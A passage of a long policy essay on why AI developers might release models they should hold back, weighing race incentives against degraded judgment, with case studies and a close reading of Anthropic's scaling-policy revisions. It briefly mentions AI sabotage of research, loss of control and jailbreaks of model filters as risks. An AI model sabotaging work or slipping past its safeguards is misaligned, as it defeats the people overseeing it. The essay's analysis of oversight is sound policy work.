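A developer that cannot reach an agreement can still include an escape clause in its rule, which lets it relax the rule if less careful rivals are about to overtake it. Under a clause METR suggested in 2023, a developer could continue scaling "in some scenarios" if it believed that the risks from other developers' continued scaling were unacceptably high, and if it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments on limits for everyone, including itself, and tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

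In a race, such a clause limits the developer's loss if the rival releases, because the developer gets 2 by invoking it instead of 0 by holding alone. The clause may also deter the rival. If the rival expects the developer to invoke it, the rival compares 6 with 2, just as it would under a conditional commitment. METR's version is an imperfect deterrent because it depends on what the developer believes about other companies' risks, and a rival cannot observe those beliefs.

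A clause that depends on a developer's belief is particularly weak against misjudgment. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, each with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. Each estimates the other's risk correctly but puts its own at only 0.5 percent. Both conclude that the rival's model is four times as dangerous as theirs, and both invoke the clause to stop a company they consider less careful from winning.

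Requiring leaders to admit publicly that their scaling is no longer safe makes the clause harder to abuse, but it would not have stopped the Thursday launch under either diagnosis. Leaders who sincerely put the risk at half a percent would see no need for an exception. If they knew the risk was 2 percent, they could still avoid the admission by finding the model below the threshold, because the test results were ambiguous.

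In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that METR's wording reflected too much confidence that tests would clearly reveal danger, or that policymakers would assume AI is dangerous until proven safe. He would now tone down the language about unacceptable and immediate risk. He still thinks responsible developers should not slow down alone when others won't.

A clause could leave less room for misjudgment if it depended on something outsiders could check, such as a rival's release of an equally capable model without the required safeguards. It could also let the developer relax only the safeguards the rival had omitted. But that would let the least careful company set everyone else's standard for each safeguard it omitted.

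### Remedies applied to the wrong problem

If a developer mistakes a real race for a judgment problem and binds itself, it gets 0 in the dilemma and will probably repeal the rule. If it keeps the rule, it loses customers and influence to less careful rivals, though the public may still benefit from its restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company is better able to draw others toward responsible practices when it leads the field. He concedes that leading also speeds the field up, and his company benefits from an argument for staying in front.

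The opposite mistake is to coordinate developers who share a misjudgment. In the earlier example, releasing a model was worth 10 units, a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and the biased team estimated the risk at a quarter of its true level. Suppose two such teams agree to hold any model whose risk they put above 10 percent. They will then release any model with a true risk below 40 percent, including the dangerous one, whose risk is 28 percent but which they put at 7 percent. Each team can keep the agreement and still lose 18 units on average when it releases that model. A third developer with better judgment might have held its model but now releases it because it meets the industry standard.

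This second mistake may be harder to correct. A company that binds itself in a race quickly notices that it is losing customers. Developers who agree on a lax standard may see nothing wrong until there is an accident, and by then auditors and regulators may have built their own procedures around the standard.

Better information about the risk has different effects under the two diagnoses. A clearer test would help a team that believes the risk is half a percent, provided the team cannot explain the result away. The test would not help people who already believe the risk is 2 percent and release because of the rival, unless the result reaches someone who can change the payoffs, such as customers or legislators. Better information could also help if the rival had misjudged the risk, since a better-informed rival might prefer mutual restraint.

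Regulators in other industries have faced a similar problem. In *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies*, Robert Kagan and John Scholz (1984) describe three ways regulators can see a firm that breaks the law. If they see an amoral calculator, which breaks the law when doing so is profitable, they should act as police and make violations expensive. If they see a political citizen, which disobeys rules it considers unreasonable, they should act as politicians, explaining the rules and adjusting them when the firm's objections are sound. If they see an organizationally incompetent firm, which breaks the law through poor management, they should act as consultants. Kagan and Scholz think each picture fits some firms, and that regulators who rely on only one will make mistakes. Strict policing can make a firm that was willing to comply resentful and secretive,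 while a calculating firm can exploit a regulator who acts as a friendly adviser.

A developer caught in a race resembles the calculator, since it will change its behavior only if the payoffs change. But it may also welcome enforcement, provided its rival faces it too. A company with degraded judgment is closest to the incompetent firm, though a consultant may not be enough. A badly managed firm may know it needs advice, whereas a team that is sure its model is safe has no reason to take any. The political citizen fits neither diagnosis, but developers can behave like one, as Karnofsky suggests when he worries that staff who find a requirement unreasonable will meet its wording and ignore its purpose.

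### Measures that help under both diagnoses

Since a regulator will often be unsure which kind of company it faces, measures that work for both are especially useful, such as an outside assessor who can stop a release. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* notes that sign-off by a responsible third party improves a lab's decisions and also assures other labs that it is behaving responsibly. The assessor has no launch to protect, so their estimate of the risk does not shrink as the release date approaches. If the assessor can stop every developer, none has to fear being the only one to hold back a release.

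An assessor with power over only one developer solves only the problem of judgment. In the dilemma, that developer still gets 0 when its rival releases, so it may try to end the arrangement or find a more lenient assessor. The determined rival would never volunteer, because it does better in an open race. The power to stop a release therefore needs to be backed by a legal duty that covers all developers.

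A common assessor would also make it less likely that one optimistic developer releases what the others rightly hold back. If one equally accurate assessor applied the same method to the models of all five careful developers described earlier, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41 to 10 percent, though a single error could then lead to the release of all five.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed something close to this, modeled on aircraft regulation. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models to qualified outsiders, who would test for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with safeguards against political favoritism. Amodei warned that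 fixed lists of requirements are risky because, in Anthropic's experience, rules that matter little can take up nearly all of the compliance work.

His late-November proposal covers earlier stages of development. According to Diario TI, companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that developers could not pass without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei gives no values for them.

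Anthropic has adopted a similar waiting period for itself, but it lasts only 14 days. Amodei admits that this is far shorter than the wait he wants the law to require. The difference would make sense if companies lose ground to competitors by waiting alone but not when they all wait, although a company might also choose a short wait because it doubts that a longer one is necessary.

The waiting period would leave some of the race unchanged, because American law does not bind Chinese developers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as a determined rival in September, telling reporters, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei also rejects a full pause partly for this reason, but thinks American companies have room to slow down, since they are sometimes six to 12 months ahead. If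 each new generation of models lost the full 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a 12-month lead after four. His plan therefore combines the waiting period with talks with China and limits on its access to chips, which would slow China whether or not it agreed.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the required reports and audits would have much effect. He does not see how to write a risk-report requirement that would keep an unwilling company from complying only on paper. Other critics want a ban instead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

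### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is the existing law closest to these proposals. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks to society, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They decide for themselves whether they have done enough to release a model. But since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

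California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents. This turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty, but the company writes the policy and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Penalties cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is little for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November.

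SB 53 also treats the two versions of the Thursday launch differently. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Leaders could be breaking the law if they announced that the model was below the threshold while believing otherwise, but might not be if they had sincerely convinced themselves that it was and a court found their belief reasonable. The law is therefore weaker against degraded judgment, and a prosecutor would need evidence of what the leaders believed.

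New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are laws of the same kind. Amodei describes all three state laws as transparency legislation and wants to go beyond them. Disclosure can embarrass a company that misjudges a risk and help rivals check on one another, but it does not give an outsider the power to stop a launch.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those measures could improve a company's judgment if the auditor is independent. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it adds no penalty for a company that wants to race. Paul Christiano had warned in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary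 adoption of release policies was no substitute for regulation, and the same applies to the accord.

### Who gains from shared rules

Rules that bind every developer can still favor some of them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race he wants to slow. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which a leading firm shapes the rules to protect itself.

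The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, according to UA.News. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, and that business loses power over an issue as it becomes politically important. AI regulation is now a very public question, but companies' lobbying is less public than their essays. A draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws, although Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further. One of the company's main lobbyists has since promised to revise the draft. Axios reported that New York Assemblymember Alex Bores has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

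A company's self-interest in a proposed rule does not show that the rule is bad. In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers gain from a rule that makes them hold, so companies in a real race would lobby for one. Companies that wanted protection from newcomers would also lobby for shared rules, and might give the same public reasons. Opponents have interests too. Jensen Huang, who rejects a slowdown, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers.

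The details of a rule are better evidence of whom it would burden than its sponsor's motives are. Requiring expensive paperwork from every developer would hurt small companies most. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would first delay whichever company was leading. Amodei wants his rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to set the threshold. Their choice will determine whether start-ups and developers of open models have to comply.

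## What observations would tell the two diagnoses apart?

A regulator choosing between these remedies needs to know why a developer would release a model it should hold back. The regulator cannot tell from the release alone, because both diagnoses predict it.

Evidence of what people at the company believed before the release, and of how their conduct changed when the deadline or the rival changed, is more useful than knowing the outcome. Most risky releases end without a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would fit a knowing gamble as well as a sincere mistake. The investigator also has to consider whether the release was reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

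### What each diagnosis predicts

| Observation | Degraded judgment | Race incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Private risk estimates as the launch approaches, with no new evidence | Fall | Stay the same |
| Timing of departures from the rule | Near the developer's own deadlines, with or without a close rival | Soon after rivals' releases, or just before expected ones |
| Outsiders with the same evidence and no stake | Estimate a higher risk than the developer does | Roughly agree with the developer's private estimate |
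| Equal limits on all developers | The developer sees little need for them | The developer seeks them, unless it expects to win an open race |
| Decision-makers' later view | They call the release a mistake | They say they would do it again in the same position |
| Changes to the rule | Late and quiet, often by reinterpreting a result | Early and open, with rivals given as the reason |

The most direct test is to compare estimates based on the same evidence. A company could randomly assign half its assessors to receive a file of test results eight weeks before a launch and the other half to receive the same file in launch week. If the launch-week group gives lower estimates, pressure has probably affected its judgment. If both groups estimate 2 percent and the company releases anyway, misjudgment in launch week does not explain the release. With a dozen assessors, one launch would reveal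 only a large difference, so the company would have to repeat the test over several launches.

Timing is harder to interpret. A company that drops a safeguard a week after a rival's launch may be responding to its incentives, but the launch may also have made its leaders want a lower estimate of the risk, as the research on motivated beliefs suggests. Timing therefore helps distinguish race incentives only from misjudgment caused by something other than the rival's launch, such as a deadline promised to investors. Two companies may also release at about the same time because they received the same new chips in the same quarter.

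Investigators should compare outsiders' assessments of the evidence with the developer's private estimate, since its published estimate may differ. They should also choose which developers to examine before learning which ones released. Otherwise, because of the unilateralist's curse, the sample will contain mostly optimistic developers.

What the decision-makers later think of their decision is most informative after the pressure has passed but before anyone knows how the release turned out. After an accident, nearly everyone will call the decision a mistake, including people who knew the odds and would have accepted them again. A team that badly misjudged the risk may see nothing to regret if a year passes without an accident.

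Changes to the rule are probably the weakest evidence in the table. A developer that foresees a race can defend relaxing its rule, and may want rivals to know exactly what it will do. A team that talks itself into a favorable reading of the results doesn't need to change the rule. But a company that knows it is taking a risk also has a reason to keep quiet, so the lack of an announced change doesn't show which diagnosis is right.

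### How the evidence can mislead

Leaders who privately put the risk at 2 percent may publish an estimate of half a percent, which makes them look like a team with degraded judgment. Private records are better evidence than published estimates, though people who expect investigators to read their messages will write less down.

Support for regulation can mislead in the other direction. A company risks little by calling for a law that is unlikely to pass, and a leading company may hope the law will burden its competitors. Support is more credible when the proposed rule would have delayed the company's own last model, and when its lobbyists argue for the same rule in private. Even sincere support doesn't prove good judgment, because a developer that underestimates only the risk from its own models may want limits on everyone because it thinks its rivals are dangerous.

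The lack of a binding rule is no sign of good judgment either, since a biased team may not notice its bias. Adopting a rule doesn't prove that a developer knows its judgment is biased, because it might bind itself to persuade a rival to wait or to please its staff, and people sometimes choose commitments by mistake.

*How Robust is Commitment Demand?* (Suchy and Toussaert, 2024) surveys more than 50 economic studies that offered people ways to restrict their own later choices. The share who accepted ranged from 11 to 93 percent. Some of that variation must come from differences among the people and among the commitments offered, but Suchy and Toussaert suspect that some comes from confusion. They cite an experiment by Carrera and colleagues in which about half the people who took up contracts to go to the gym more often also took up contracts to go less often, though someone who wants help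 with exercise has no use for both. In other studies, people accepted commitments and then failed to keep them, or never used them.

These were individuals making small choices, and a company's board may think longer before it adopts a policy, but a company can make a similar mistake. If it promises the public that it will wait until its filters are ready and promises customers a fixed launch date, the two promises may conflict. An investigator who counts only the safety policy will overestimate how seriously the company has thought about restraining itself. If the company later repeals the policy, it may have changed its mind under pressure, or it may never have wanted the policy.

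### Putting several observations together

Since no single observation is decisive, an investigator has to combine them. Bayes' rule gives the method. The investigator starts with odds between the two explanations, then multiplies them by how much more likely each observation is under one explanation than under the other:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under race incentives ÷ its probability under degraded judgment)

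Suppose an investigator assumes that only one of the two explanations is true and starts out thinking them equally likely. She then learns that a company has twice dropped a safeguard within days of a rival's release. She thinks this had a 70 percent chance of happening under race incentives and a 30 percent chance under degraded judgment, so she now gives race incentives a probability of 70 percent.

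She then obtains the company's private estimates and finds that outsiders with the same evidence put the risk much higher. She gives this a probability of 0.2 under race incentives and 0.6 under degraded judgment. The odds fall to

7/3 × 0.2/0.6 = 7/9

which puts race incentives at 7/16, or about 44 percent. After two fairly informative observations, she is nearly back where she started. The release itself would not have moved her at all, because its probability was about the same under both explanations.

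However, the two observations cancel out only because she assumed that the causes exclude each other. If competition also distorts judgment, both causes could be present. Suppose she instead assigns a probability of one-third each to race incentives alone, degraded judgment alone, and both together. If both are present, she would expect to see both the well-timed departures (probability 0.7) and the gap between insiders and outsiders (probability 0.6).

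| Explanation | Starting probability | Departures follow rivals | Outsiders see more risk | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race incentives alone | 33% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 19% |
| Degraded judgment alone | 33% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 24% |
| Both | 33% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 57% |

The same evidence that left her undecided between two explanations now favors a combination of them. Someone who argues about whether a company was reckless or deluded may therefore be ruling out the most likely answer, which is that it was both.

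The method also shows how much possible deception weakens a piece of evidence. Suppose the two single explanations again start at even odds, and a company publishes a low estimate. The probability of its doing so might be 0.8 under degraded judgment and 0.6 under race incentives, since a company that knew better might publish the same figure. The probability of race incentives then falls only from 50 to 43 percent. If the low estimate instead appears in private notes that nobody expected outsiders to read, its probability might still be 0.8 under degraded judgment but just 0.1 under race incentives. The probability of race incentives would then fall from 50 to 11 percent.

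Multiplying in this way assumes that, under each explanation, one observation doesn't make the other more likely. If a newspaper and a Senate committee both report the departures but rely on the same former employee, the investigator has only one observation, and counting it twice would wrongly take her from 70 to 84 percent. The probabilities are also her own judgments, and nobody has enough examples of AI releases to measure them. Researchers in other fields have had better data for questions of the same form, and their work gives some idea of what an investigator of AI developers would need.

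### Did Wall Street believe in the housing boom?

The bankers who securitized home loans before the 2008 financial crisis may have known that house prices would crash and continued because they earned large bonuses, or they may have believed that prices would hold. Their work at the bank would look much the same in either case. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, which Bénabou cites, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied the bankers' own home purchases to find out which was true.

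They drew 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the securitization industry's main conference in 2006. For comparison, they chose 400 analysts at similar financial firms who covered companies outside homebuilding, and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. Public records showed when each person had bought and sold property. If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes during the boom of 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more.

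They did neither. In 2005, the managers bought about 12 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with seven for the analysts and eight for the lawyers. The gap with the analysts was statistically significant after adjustment for age and for whether people already owned several homes, but the gap with the lawyers was not. From 2000 to 2010, the managers' housing portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts', and the timing and location of their trades accounted for more than half the difference.

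Cheng and colleagues tested several reasons why managers who knew about the bubble might still have bought homes. The managers' loans were about the same size relative to the price as everyone else's, which is evidence against the idea that they borrowed more to leave lenders with the risk. Rising bonuses might also explain the purchases, but the analysts' incomes rose too, and the managers' purchases were no more cautious relative to income than those of the other groups, though the income data were poor. Managers who sold mortgage securities, the group most likely to be accused of knowingly passing on bad assets, did worse in their own housing trades than managers who bought those securities.

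This is good evidence that the average mid-level manager was not making a fully informed gamble. It is not direct evidence about chief executives, and Cheng and colleagues could not see whether people had bet against housing in other ways. Their tests can help show whether managers knew about the bubble, but they note that the tests cannot show why managers were unaware, and that bad incentives can distort beliefs. The study therefore leaves open whether bonuses helped produce the ignorance. It also leaves open whether even a perfectly rational manager could have spotted the bubble. However, an early version of the paper (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) found that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did with theirs, which suggests that some people outside Wall Street judged the market better.

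An AI equivalent would need a private choice that loses staff money or safety if the danger is real, along with a comparison group and reliable records. Company shares are a poor measure, because employees may hold them out of loyalty and a risky release can raise their price. Extreme risks are also harder to study this way, because someone who expects a catastrophe to reach everybody has little to gain by rearranging their savings, whereas a homeowner who expects prices to fall can sell.

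Smaller dangers are easier to study. If employees privately think a new model is bad at resisting fraudulent instructions, they may refuse to let it handle their own bank accounts. Researchers could compare their refusal rate with that of equally well-paid engineers in other industries who have access to the same product. They could also pay employees for accurate, confidential forecasts about the next few months, such as whether outside testers will get past a model's filters within 90 days. If the forecasts are as pessimistic as those of informed outsiders and the company releases the model anyway, at least its staff can see the problem. Like the home purchases, the forecasts would not reveal what the chief executive believes.

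### Calculation or habit at NASA

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber-like O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The official inquiry found that NASA managers had gone ahead despite objections from engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and had apparently broken rules about reporting the dispute to their superiors. NASA needed frequent flights to earn money from commercial satellites, and the public explanation was that managers had knowingly taken a risk to keep to the schedule.

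The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same view. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she recounts choosing the accident as an example of organizational misconduct and examining three of the most controversial rule violations. After more than a year, she discovered that NASA's rules had allowed what the managers did. She abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews.

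Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) reports that engineers originally predicted no abnormal damage to the boosters. When damage appeared, they treated it as a greater risk, analyzed it, and then reclassified it as acceptable. Each decision seemed sensible to them at the time because they expected problems in a new kind of reusable spacecraft, most flights had no booster damage, and each incident seemed to have its own cause. Over the years they came to accept more and more damage, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

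On the night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the forecast by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting, but their charts contained errors and NASA's managers challenged them harshly. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and when they returned they recommended flying. According to Vaughan, all but one of the company's engineers still expected further damage rather than a catastrophe. She thinks the schedule mattered a great deal, mostly by shaping what seemed reasonable before anybody weighed costs and benefits.

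Two investigators without engineering training later plotted booster damage against temperature for all previous launches and found a clear relationship. The engineers had the data but had never made that chart. This fits the degraded-judgment diagnosis, which predicts that outsiders will see what insiders miss in the same evidence, although the investigators knew which fault to look for.

Vaughan's account also shows a weakness in the test of launch-week estimates. NASA's tolerance for damage had grown over several years, so an investigator who compared January's estimate with one from three months earlier might have found no change. An unchanged estimate can mean that judgment is sound or that it went wrong long ago. To distinguish the two, the investigator would have to compare current standards with those the team set before it had any launches to defend.

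Vaughan's critics doubt that she has ruled out calculation. Meiksins (1997), in his *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of her case persuasive, but objects that people can follow the rules and still do wrong, so showing that managers followed procedure doesn't prove they believed the launch was safe. He adds that Vaughan had relatively limited access to events at Thiokol. Its engineers made an extremely unusual recommendation not to launch, even though they lacked firm data, so they may have been more worried beforehand than her records show.

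Other evidence is hard to classify. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. He did not settle whether managers believed their own figure or meant it for outsiders. An investigator comparing a developer's published estimate with its engineers' private ones would face the same uncertainty.

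After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the accident board concluded that both this disaster and the loss of *Challenger* had causes in the way NASA was organized, according to *System Effects*. Engineers and managers had grown used to foam debris striking the shuttle, much as their predecessors had grown used to damaged O-rings. Because the same pattern recurred with different people, it supports Vaughan's explanation, but she worked with the board, so its conclusion is not fully independent of hers.

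Vaughan also cites Peter Grabosky's study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. An investigator guided by that study would start with a 12 percent probability of calculation instead of 50, and the well-timed departures in the earlier example would raise it only to 24 percent. But public bodies seldom face rivals like those of an AI developer, and 17 known cases of misconduct are a small and unusual sample, so the study is a weak reason to abandon even odds.

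To repeat Vaughan's work at an AI company, a researcher would need dated test results, drafts, meeting notes and every version of the thresholds, covering several generations of models. She would also need separate interviews with the people involved, including outside testers, since Meiksins's main doubt concerns what the contractor knew. Vaughan had most of this only because a presidential commission could force NASA to hand over its records. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI, by contrast, cannot read its Slack messages.

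Such an archive could show whether a company decided that a test was uninformative before or after a model failed it. If each new model fails another test and the team finds a new reason to discount the test each time, the team's behavior resembles that of the boosters. But each reason might be correct, because early tests of new technology are often poor. The researcher would have to judge each reason separately, preferably without knowing which result the company had wanted.

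Even an explicit calculation might not show which diagnosis is right. Ford's internal documents compared the cost of correcting a dangerous flaw in its Pinto car with the value of the lives that accidents would take. Many people regard this as the classic case of a company knowingly trading safety for profit, but Francis Cullen, who studied the case, told Vaughan that Ford's officials may have thought they were following the normal practice of a competitive industry. They knew the numbers but may not have seen anything wrong with acting on them.

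### Why inflation rose in the 1970s

American inflation was low in the early 1960s and passed 10 percent twice in the 1970s and early 1980s. Economists have offered two explanations that closely match the two diagnoses. Either policymakers understood the economy but had an incentive to create inflation, or they misunderstood it.

Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983) developed the incentive explanation from Kydland and Prescott's model, in which a government tempted to create surprise inflation ends up with higher inflation and no lower unemployment. In a simple version, inflation settles at

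π = a(1 − k)u* ÷ b

Here u* is the natural rate of unemployment (the level unemployment settles at when inflation matches what people expect), k is the fraction of that rate that policymakers aim for, a is how strongly surprise inflation reduces unemployment, and b is how much policymakers dislike inflation. If k is below 1, a higher natural rate gives policymakers more reason to inflate. Inflation should therefore have risen with the natural rate in the 1970s and fallen when that rate later declined, even if nobody made a mistake.

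Peter Ireland (1999) tested this prediction with quarterly American data from 1960 to 1997. He derived the relationship between inflation and unemployment that the theory requires and found that the data fit it over the long run. The theory could account for both the rise in inflation and its later fall, but it explained shorter-term movements less well.

But mistaken policymakers could have produced a similar pattern. If the natural rate rises without their noticing, they will think unemployment is too high, try to reduce it, and cause inflation. It is hard to distinguish this mistake from policymakers who know the natural rate deliberately pushing unemployment below it if the only data are on inflation and unemployment. Ireland's results therefore show only that incentives could explain the inflation.

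To find out what policymakers believed, Christina Romer and David Romer (2002) read records of Federal Reserve meetings, officials' speeches and testimony, and the forecasts policymakers had at the time. They found that in the 1960s officials came to think the country could have permanently lower unemployment in return for somewhat higher inflation. In the 1970s, officials gave up that idea but were too optimistic about how low unemployment could safely go, and for a time they doubted that a weak economy would do much to reduce inflation. Policy changed as these beliefs changed. Romer and Romer concluded that mistaken ideas were the main cause.

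This is more direct evidence than Ireland's, but officials might have adopted, or at least voiced, ideas because they made an easy policy respectable. Arthur Burns, who led the Federal Reserve for most of the 1970s, said in a 1979 lecture that the Fed had the power to stop the inflation but that the political climate held it back. This suggests that officials gave in to pressure they recognized, though Burns also had a reputation to protect and may have preferred blaming politics to admitting an error.

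An AI version of Ireland's test would need comparable figures, for many releases by several developers, on how long each model spent in safety testing and how close the nearest rival was. If testing got shorter as rivals got closer, race incentives could explain it, but so could judgment that worsens under competition. The researcher would learn more from an event that changed the rivalry without revealing anything about the model, such as a factory fire that delayed a competitor's chips. Leaders who were releasing early only because of that competitor should then take the extra time, while leaders who had convinced themselves the model was safe would probably launch on schedule.

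A version of Romer and Romer's test would need a record of what leaders believed at each decision. The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, but AI developers have no comparable duty. A law could require them to deposit dated risk estimates and minutes of release meetings with an archive that made them public after a similar delay. Some people would speak more carefully if they knew their words would become public. With that delay, several generations of models might also be in use before anyone could read why the company had released the first.

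## What does Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment show?

Outsiders have no such archive for Anthropic, but the company publishes a log of changes to its release policy. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite that removed the pause commitment in February 2026, has also explained his reasons at length. These sources are enough to apply part of the table of predictions.

### The promise and its exception

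Anthropic adopted its policy in September 2023 and, 20 months later, still described it as a promise to stop if necessary. In the summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Some staff encouraged this reading. Hubinger, who helped draft the policy, defended such policies in 2023 as pauses done right. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself in advance, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

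The pause commitment had an exception from the start. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's reckless scaling made a global catastrophe imminent and AI could help with the defense. Version 2.0, from October 2024, broadened the exception considerably. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's own capability thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

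In a case like the Thursday launch, the 2023 exception would not have excused the company from waiting for its filters, because a rival's ordinary product launch is not an extreme emergency. The 2024 exception might have, if the rival's model was equally capable and had weaker filters. Anthropic had therefore made its pause commitment conditional on rivals' conduct 16 months before dropping it, but the change was in a footnote, and many readers still treated the commitment as firm.

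In Version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance to decide whether a model had reached a threshold. Staff instead had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below it. The company said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The new method was a mixed protection against degraded judgment, because staff had to justify going ahead but had more freedom to choose the evidence.

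### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which defines the kinds of thieves the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched with ASL-3 safeguards.

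The company gave technical reasons for the amendment. At this level, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft. Few employees would be able to steal the weights. For the threshold concerning AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the AI, which could happen without theft.

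These reasons are plausible, but the timing was convenient for Anthropic. Karnofsky recalls that people disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a sophisticated engineer with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks the company probably meets that lower standard. Under the stricter reading, Anthropic would have had to delay its model or release it in breach of its own policy. The amendment resolved the disagreement by setting a standard Anthropic could meet.

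### What version 3.0 changed

The policy that took effect on February 24, 2026 was a complete rewrite.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Promise not to train or release it, with an escape clause | No general promise to wait |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against state-backed thieves | A requirement at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
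| AI able to replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must show that it has made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Requirements attached to thresholds | A public Roadmap of nonbinding goals |
| Regular assessment of overall risk | No equivalent | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic had previously presented some of those industry-wide measures as its own commitments. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

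Version 3.0 didn't weaken any safeguard already in use, but GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't maintain even those safeguards.

The Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. In them, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead largely because other developers' models would create similar risks anyway, the board and the Long Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In its 2023 escape clause, METR asked for similar admissions, but only from developers that invoked the clause.

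The Roadmap is supposed to keep staff working urgently on safeguards without the threat of a pause. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The company had built an automated system to find jailbreaks and judged that the system did at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. This is modest evidence that a public target can work without a severe penalty. But Anthropic chose the target and graded the result, and meeting the target did not require postponing a launch.

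### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 contains the remaining promises to delay. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic promises that if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. A company with a large lead loses little by waiting, so race incentives are weak and the promise mainly protects against misjudgment. But the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a company under pressure could misjudge its lead too.

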